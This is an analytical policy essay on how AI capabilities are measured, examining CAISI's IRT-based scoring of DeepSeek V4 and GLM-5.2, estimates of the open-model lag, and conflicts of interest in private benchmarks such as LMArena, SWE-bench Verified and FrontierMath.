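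The remaining option is to measure what happens when people use a system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, describes how organizations can design their own assessments of real-world effects, which ARIA also aims to measure. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Civil rights groups want more assessments of this kind. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations, describes a test of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance found that the most consequential choices were the early ones about what to measure, and that manual checks caught made-up answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

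Studies of use measure what a housing agency or hospital needs to know, but they are slow, and their results also depend on the users, their training and local procedures. If one hospital reports good results with one model and a second hospital reports bad results with another, the difference may have nothing to do with the models. A national table of comparable scores therefore cannot rest on such studies alone. Running both these studies and narrow tests on the same models could show which tests predict success in practice, and this is probably the most useful research that NIST could pay for here.

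### The example of temperature

People made useful thermometers long before physicists had a satisfactory theory of temperature. If scientists had insisted on a definition first, they would have had no readings to build a theory from. Lord Kelvin's eventual definition described an ideal gas in a perfect engine, which nobody could build. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), a paper about measuring the strength of statistical evidence, recounts this history and borrows the philosopher Hasok Chang's term "epistemic iteration" for the process in which scientists use a rough instrument to improve the theory, use the theory to improve the instrument, and repeat. They never reach complete certainty, but the measurements get better.

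This is a good argument for testing AI systems before philosophers agree on what "reasoning" is, but it gives little support for publishing a score for general capability as though the iteration were over. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against melting ice year after year, because ice melts at nearly the same temperature everywhere. Evaluators have no such fixed point, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks and evaluators replace their tests every year or two. Keeping some hidden questions in use across several versions of a test would give evaluators a rough substitute.

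Early instruments could also show that one room was warmer than another without assigning degrees. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) still counts a property as a quantity even if its values can only be put in order, with no defined meaning for the differences or ratios between them. Evaluators need no more theory than this to rank models on stated tasks. But to claim that a rise from 40 to 60 percent is as large a gain in ability as a rise from 60 to 80, they need a scale with equal steps, which a percentage of correct answers does not provide.

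## A government score for overall capability: the DeepSeek V4 evaluation

CAISI has published overall capability scores on a scale designed to have equal steps, including one in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST released the evaluation on May 1, 2026, a week after DeepSeek released the model. CAISI's main finding was that V4 was "about 8 months" behind the frontier.

### How CAISI ran the tests

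CAISI could work this fast partly because V4 is an open-weight model. CAISI ran it on cloud processors under its own control, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check the installation, it reran GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and got DeepSeek's published score of about 90 percent. The match rules out a serious fault, but each GPQA question needs only one answer, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only when the model uses tools over many steps.

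CAISI reported results from nine tests in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For tests that require tools, it gave every model the same scaffolding, a simple agent from UK AISI's Inspect software that repeatedly calls a tool and reads the result. Every model also got the same token budget on each test. Text that the model writes counts fully against the budget, but text that it reads counts for much less, so an agent can reread a long program without using much of its budget.

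Two of the tests, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, used hidden items. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new program passes.

CAISI says it committed to its test suite in advance and did not choose tests by their results. Outsiders have to trust this claim, because CAISI published it together with the results.

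### From right answers to one number

CAISI combined the results with item response theory (IRT). Each language model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This method can compare models that took partly different tests because it accounts for how hard each model's tasks were.

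CAISI then converted the abilities into points, which it calls "Elo" after the chess rating system. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Model | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds on any given task should be higher by a factor of:

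3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

How much that matters depends on the task:

| V4's chance of success | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 113 | 99% |

A 12.5-fold difference in odds is therefore very large on hard tasks and barely noticeable on easy ones, and it does not mean that GPT-5.5 is 12.5 times as capable.

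### Why the averages show smaller ratios

This factor does not appear in the scores on individual tests. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 scored 44 percent. Those scores correspond to odds of 3.5 and 0.79, a ratio of only 4.5.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 solves 95, 50 and 5 percent of them. If GPT-5.5 had 12.5 times V4's odds of solving each task, it would solve 99.6, 93 and 40 percent. The averages would be 50 percent for V4 and 77 percent for GPT-5.5, an odds ratio of only 3.4. A stronger model can't gain much on tasks that both models nearly always solve, so including those tasks narrows the gap between the averages. PortBench also gives partial credit, whereas the formula is for tasks that a model either solves or fails. CAISI did not explain how it applied the formula to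 partial-credit scores.

The same calculation for all nine tests gives:

| Test | Hidden items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 96% | 91% | 90% | 2.7 |
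| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99% | 94% | 96% | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100% | 92% | 97% | Undefined |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% | 4.4 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 5.2 |

The ratio of 4.1 on SMT 2025 comes from about two questions out of 58, so it means little. Otherwise V4 is close to GPT-5.5 on the public science and mathematics tests and far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and hacking.

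Contamination could explain part of this pattern, since V4 did badly on both hidden tests. But the largest ratio is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI later described as public. V4 also did fairly well on SWE-bench Verified, where models use tools over many steps, so a general weakness at multi-step tool use doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Nine tests are too few to separate the effects of secrecy, difficulty and kind of work.

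V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 tasks and used IRT to fill in the rest. This method assumes that the tasks hard for other models were hard for V4 too.

### Eight months or two

To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model with a similar overall score and compared release dates. V4 came out on April 24, 2026, and its closest match was GPT-5, from August 2025. CAISI's chart also has trend lines for the best American and Chinese models, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead.

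CAISI then did the same with the scores DeepSeek had published. On those, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. For example, DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives V4 80.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.6 80.8 percent. In CAISI's common set-up, V4 got 74 percent and Opus 4.6 got 79 percent. DeepSeek had tested V4 with its own scaffolding and up to 500 steps per task. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffolding and token budget.

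CAISI and DeepSeek disagree less than "eight versus two" suggests, because DeepSeek never claimed to be two months behind. Its report states that V4's reasoning trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" and that open models still lag behind closed ones at programming with tools. V4 solved 67 percent of 30 private tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, close to the 70 percent for Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. In its analysis of the release, the Council on Foreign Relations considers DeepSeek's range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

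A buyer may also care less about V4's distance from the frontier than about its price. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model with similar enough public test scores and price per token. V4 cost less on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures. Publishing a result this favorable to a Chinese company is some evidence that CAISI is neutral.

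### One ability for five kinds of work

The formula gives each language model a single ability score. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4, so its odds of success should be about three times as high on every task. But V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance, but a threefold advantage for Opus 4.6 should have shown up in at least one of the four tests.

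The comparison with GPT-5.5 has a similar problem. Averaging could reduce a factor of 12.5 to the 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified only if both models nearly always solve, or nearly always fail, the great majority of the tasks. Flawed grading may contribute by making some tasks almost impossible. More likely, the two models differ less on this test than on hacking, and a single ability score cannot represent that.

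CAISI chose this version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model, because it is simple and predicts well. When models take the same tasks, the method estimates each model's ability from its total score alone. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* calls this property the "sufficiency of sum scores". A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can therefore get the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

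Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that a single ability may be enough to describe language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. The paper tests this on five MMLU subjects, but these contain only multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the results reveal little about whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at hacking.

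Broader studies find that test scores share a strong common element but also reflect separate abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews one study that identified three such abilities, including reasoning and comprehension. The average correlation between pairs of tests in that study was 0.56, which means that scores on one test account for about 31 percent of the variation in scores on the other. Another study found an average correlation of 0.73, or about 53 percent of the variation. With correlations of this size, an overall score is informative but a poor guide to any one kind of work.

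Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a similar scale at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and they concede that a single number does not fully capture capability. They give each benchmark its own slope:

score = σ( slope × (capability − difficulty) )

Here σ is the same logistic function that CAISI uses. A steep slope means a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score. CAISI uses the same slope for every task, so it cannot account for some tests separating strong models from weak ones less sharply than others. Ho and colleagues gave each test its own slope, but still found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. They suggest this is because developers train for different strengths.

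### Equal weights and tests near 100 percent

CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine reported tests in its domain, so it counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Equal weights leave little room for manipulation, but nobody has shown that abstract puzzles make up a fifth of general capability, and a hospital or a software company would choose different weights.

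Equally weighted tests also differ in how much they influence the ranking. In IRT, the information that a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when the model has a 50 percent chance of success. At 96 percent, it is about 15 percent of that maximum. Since every model in CAISI's table scored at least 90 percent on all three mathematics tests, those tests have little effect on the ranking. PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and hacking account for most of the separation between the models.

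*Lost in Benchmarks?*, which applied IRT to widely used tests, also raises the problem of poor separation among top models. CAISI would learn more from harder mathematics problems than from a fourth test of the same difficulty.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 therefore strongly affect the result, and outsiders cannot run either one under the same conditions as CAISI. Of the three tests where V4 was clearly far behind, only the hacking test is public. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

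### What the error margin leaves out

V4's margin of 28 points either way looks small. If GPT-5 is level with V4, American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is roughly two weeks of progress.

Replacing DeepSeek's choice of tests and settings with CAISI's moved the estimated lag by six months. The margin of error treats the benchmarks as fixed, so it doesn't include any of that difference. CAISI could show how much the choice matters by recalculating the lag with one benchmark left out at a time, then one domain, and publishing the range. It could also publish an interval for the lag itself, which the May evaluation does not include.

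The number of language models is another source of doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that some traditional ways of fitting IRT become impractical with very large sets of tasks. Faster methods can produce unreliable rankings when there are few language models or their abilities do not follow a bell curve. CAISI had 35 models and did not name its fitting method. Its formula has fewer numbers to estimate than most versions of IRT, which should help. Ranking errors are unlikely to reverse a lead of 460 points, but they could easily change the order of V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, which are only 51 points apart.

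### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI maintains an index, based on the method of Ho and colleagues, that covers models comparable to V4 Pro. It does not directly check CAISI's result, because the table behind Epoch AI's analysis has no overall score for V4 Pro itself. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Another of its analyses found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

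The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up with a closed one. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

Converting the average gap of 8 index points into time gives yet another answer, about seven months. This uses Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

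| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and the American model that matches it | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro's reasoning and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, generous rule | Best open and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, strict rule | Same | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, points converted at the trend | Same | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, by country | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |

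Epoch and CAISI also measure the lag differently. CAISI counts from the release of the American model that V4 matches, while Epoch counts from the last day before the frontier became significantly better than V4. Suppose V4 exactly matches GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the next clearly better model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November. CAISI's rule gives a lag of eight months and Epoch's gives five, even if they agree on how capable V4 is.

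CAISI's figure is therefore at the high end but not an outlier. Epoch warns that its estimate of how far open models lag may be too low, because those models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. V4's lag of several months behind the frontier is well established, but whether it was five months or eight depends on definitions and the choice of tests.

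Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, because that hides which capabilities the open models have. CAISI already has the data to report a separate lag for each domain, which would address much of this objection.

### GLM-5.2 and a different set of tests

CAISI (2026) published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after the model's release. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. A separate IRT fit for hacking matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the lag in hacking was only about four months.

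Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, had read CAISI's May chart as showing a gap that widens over time. A fall from eight months to six would point the other way. But the scores on individual tests give little sign that GLM-5.2 was much better than V4:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
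| FrontierScience | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

The margins here are standard errors, not 95 percent intervals. V4 and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on the three mathematics tests. Only their hacking scores differed noticeably, yet CAISI matched V4 with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December.

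CAISI changed the suite between the two reports. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and this removed the abstract reasoning domain. It added ExploitBench, for which it lists no V4 score. The total fell from 16 benchmarks to 15. CAISI also redefined the scale slightly, so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by exactly ten, and fitted its trend lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onward. Some of the apparent two-month improvement may therefore come from the new suite.

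Readers cannot work out how much, because the July results table leaves out the overall scores that the May table included. CAISI could solve this by recalculating earlier models' scores whenever it changes the suite and printing the old and new figures side by side. It did improve the chart in July by adding a shaded band that shows which trend lines are consistent with the data.

The general pattern of scores held up better than the number of months. GLM-5.2, like V4, nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science but scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. A ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), supports that judgment.

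That ranking was soon out of date. By August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, as capable of many of the programming jobs that had driven Anthropic's revenue. CAISI's joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 covers only hacking, so it gives no estimate of the model's overall lag.

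## Who builds the benchmarks now

Of the nine tests in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI built only PortBench and a hacking test, which it assembled from challenges on an Arizona State University platform. The other seven came from outside CAISI. NIST names OpenAI as the developer of one of them, FrontierScience, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first in the evaluation. In the older tests of face recognition and text search, NIST, not the participants, supplied the test material.

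### How benchmarks left the agencies

Testing search systems in the 1990s required a huge document collection and paid assessors, and few groups besides NIST could provide both. A language model benchmark can be just a file of questions and a short grading program. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and several colleagues released MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Anyone could download it and test a model the same day, and developers soon quoted MMLU scores whenever they announced a model.

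No single organization ran MMLU for everybody. In 2022 Stanford researchers tried to fill that gap with HELM, running 30 models themselves under the same conditions, but scores still depended on how the test was run. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of three programs for running MMLU, including HELM's. The programs produced widely different scores and ranked the models differently. In the paper's own test on science questions, Mixtral-8x7B led Llama-2-7B by 13 points with one common style of prompt and by more than 38 with another.

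Two influential tests from universities followed in 2023. In SWE-bench, models repair real faults in open-source software. On Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, visitors vote on models' answers. Private organizations also began testing models continuously, as NIST does with face recognition software. Epoch AI runs benchmarks and commissions new ones, METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and the company Artificial Analysis ranks new models as they come out.

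Private testers benefited from being faster. Developers can publish scores on the day they release a model, while CAISI took a week to report on DeepSeek V4 and a month to report on GLM-5.2. Developers can also run their own models without paying retail prices. Biderman and colleagues point out that API testing costs fall most heavily on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

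Some models were never open to outside testing. To compare their first Llama model with Google's PaLM, Meta's researchers had to copy PaLM's scores from Google's report. Developers also choose which scores to publish, and they want to impress customers and investors. DeepSeek V4 looked about six months closer to the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's tests.

### Outsiders' tests in government work

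Using FrontierScience does not seem to have distorted CAISI's main result, since GPT-5.5 came first or tied for first on all nine tests. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on seven of the eight tests that have scores for both, but led by 74 percent to 72 on FrontierScience. A gap of two points could easily be chance, and DeepSeek V4 also beat Opus 4.6 there, so this is very weak evidence that the benchmark favors OpenAI's models. Still, NIST never had to answer such a question about its face tests.

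DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published on October 28, 2026, came out of a research agreement that Scale and CAISI announced in February 2025. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Experts put together the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The researchers expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but found no such relationship.

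Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but not money, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. The arrangement suits CAISI's small budget, and Fenkell said Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. But Scale sells testing and evaluation, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. Outsiders cannot check the answer key because the questions are secret.

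IFP's budget for CAISI left general capability tests mostly to industry. In a footnote, IFP adds that CAISI should still run and peer-review such tests, partly to act as an independent evaluator. The recent history of three well-known private tests supports the footnote's advice more than the staffing plan's reliance on industry.

### LMArena and the scores that nobody saw

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, leaving ties aside:

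chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also used a sample of live contests, collected from January to March 2025, to find models that developers were testing under private names. Meta tested 27 such variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Developers could test many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

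Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on LMArena, and they disclosed this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organization promised to mark retired models clearly but disputed several findings:

| Question | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately? | Apparently only some developers knew they could; no academic lab did it | Any developer, under a policy public since March 2024 |
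| How much does picking the best variant add? | About 100 points with 10 variants, or about 50 with 20 | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
| What share goes to open models? | 29.7 percent open-weight, plus 8.9 percent fully open-source | 40.9 percent |
| Does training on LMArena data help? | Yes, win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on a related test | That test has 500 fixed questions and a model as judge |

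Adding the two categories together gives 38.6 percent, which resolves most of the dispute over open models. LMArena is also right about the simulated gains, which depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The two figures, from different parts of the paper, are inconsistent because testing more variants should raise the gain.

In the study's more informative experiment, on the live site, the team entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. By a rough calculation, picking the best of 27 identical entries, each with as much measurement error as those two, would add about 22 points. New votes gradually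 remove this advantage, as LMArena points out, but it is largest when a model is new and attracts the most attention.

When the variants really differ, picking the best one finds a model that voters prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit. It becomes a problem if the public gets a different version. Meta's Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. LMArena said it was adding the publicly available version and that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

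Arena's rules dated April 30, 2026, require a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the model is not public within two weeks. These rules address the Llama 4 problem. Singh and colleagues wanted further rules, including permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. NIST's face recognition tests already have comparable rules.

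### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a program's code and a description of a bug. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it, and the fix must pass all of them. Some of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score had risen by only six points in six months, to 80.9 percent. OpenAI suspected the test. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes, it took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

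- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests also checked for features that the description left out.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models for up to 15 turns per problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the official fixes or exact details of some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone.

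If the 82 flawed problems could not be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6 percent. In July 2026, CAISI reported 89.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Assuming that CAISI ran all 500 problems, the model must have passed at least 30 of the flawed ones, either from memory or by guessing what the tests required. CAISI had kept the benchmark in its suite for months after OpenAI stopped using it.

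OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, a test on which Anthropic's models do well. But it published examples that programmers can check, and others have reached a similar view. Epoch AI, for example, labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

In February, OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8 because its own audit had found almost 30 percent of the tests "broken", according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale also built DualChem, but that benchmark has a different kind of question and its own reviewers, so the flaws in SWE-bench Pro are little evidence of flaws in DualChem. They are still a reason for someone outside Scale to check DualChem's hidden answers.

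### FrontierMath and the customer who owned the questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent of them. The following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25 percent (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. An Epoch AI contractor complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

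*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it gets only the problems. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's funding. It requested this before the benchmark was announced in November and received it just before o3 was announced.

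Epoch AI apologized. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first wrote that the contract had limited what Epoch AI could say. In a later clarification, Epoch AI conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In its reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that started the dispute, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

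There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the reported score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the 50 reserved problems. Even that test would reveal only a large discrepancy, because for a model that scores around 25 percent, a gap of up to about 13 points between the 50 reserved problems and the other 250 could be chance.

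OpenAI funded and owned FrontierMath, held most of the answers, and then announced its own score on it. TREC also had outside funders, but none of them entered its own search system in the contest.

### What private evaluators do better

Despite these problems, private evaluators produce far more results than NIST does. Scale's first release of DualChem covered about 30 models, while NIST's AITE leaderboard listed one. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team tested the latest models on its full set of 2,294 problems. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they did not come from the models' developers.

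They also tend to react faster when a test becomes unreliable, and White House officials cannot order them to stop publishing. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI rejected it, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, but only on the 484 problems it has validated on its own machines, and it discloses that it upgraded its scaffolding in February 2026.

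Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts and judge the answers for free, whereas NIST has to pay TREC's assessors. Collecting the same data would cost an agency a great deal. The votes reflect what visitors like, which isn't always what is correct, but a government test of everyday usefulness would have trouble matching their number and variety.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Several developers have already agreed to a different kind of outside check. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with the White House in late September 2026. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

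The accord covers safety, but using private firms to measure performance would raise the same question of who chooses and pays the assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who counts as a qualified or independent assessor. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes requirements for evaluators who work inside AI companies. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should also disclose their methods and the terms of their access. Under these requirements, Scale would have to explain Meta's stake in it, and Epoch AI would have to explain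 its contracts with OpenAI.

The proposals for the government's own role differ mainly in who pays and who can say no:

| Government's role | Who would pay | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of hidden data | Taxpayers, with outside groups supplying some data | Developers of closed models |
| Accreditor, voluntary version | Probably the developers tested | Any developer |
| Accreditor, mandatory version | Probably the developers tested | No large developer |
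| Clearinghouse that assigns auditors | Developers, through an opt-in fee | Any developer that stays out |
| Funder of outside evaluators | Taxpayers, or developers through a shared fund | Developers, unless funding or law requires access |
| Auditor of private tests | Taxpayers | Benchmark builders, unless officials use only audited tests |

The government could keep the hidden data, as NIST has begun to do in AITE. This would avoid a repeat of FrontierMath, because no developer would own the answers. Sending questions to closed models would still be a problem, and taxpayers would have to fund new questions every year or two.

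An accreditor would set standards and leave the testing to licensed private organizations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which companies that opt in receive a trusted mark and more legal certainty. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan is a mandatory version of this system.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect an opt-in industry fee to support them, and assign them to companies.

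The clearinghouse's weakness is that participation would be voluntary. A company with a poor model could avoid the audit and its cost, unless large customers insisted on one. The Federation of American Scientists favors private auditors partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, and whoever controlled it would control the list of approved auditors. The proposal is for safety audits, though a clearinghouse could assign performance tests in the same way.

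Under one model, a funder would pay evaluators without supervising each test. Tech Policy Press proposes a fund that pools companies' money under an independent nonprofit. Assessors would have to meet entry requirements, such as a record of similar work and good security. Because money alone does not get an evaluator access to a closed model, the Council on Foreign Relations would tie funding to access and have public-interest institutions run the evaluations. Fortune (2026) reports that a code of practice under the EU's AI Act already asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

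Auditing private tests would be closest to the peer review in IFP's footnote. Government staff would check answer keys, look for leaks and ask which scores a developer or leaderboard had left out. This would cost much less than building every test, but it would still take substantial work. OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems, little more than a quarter of one benchmark, required at least 828 individual reviews. At an hour each, those reviews would take one engineer about five months of full-time work.
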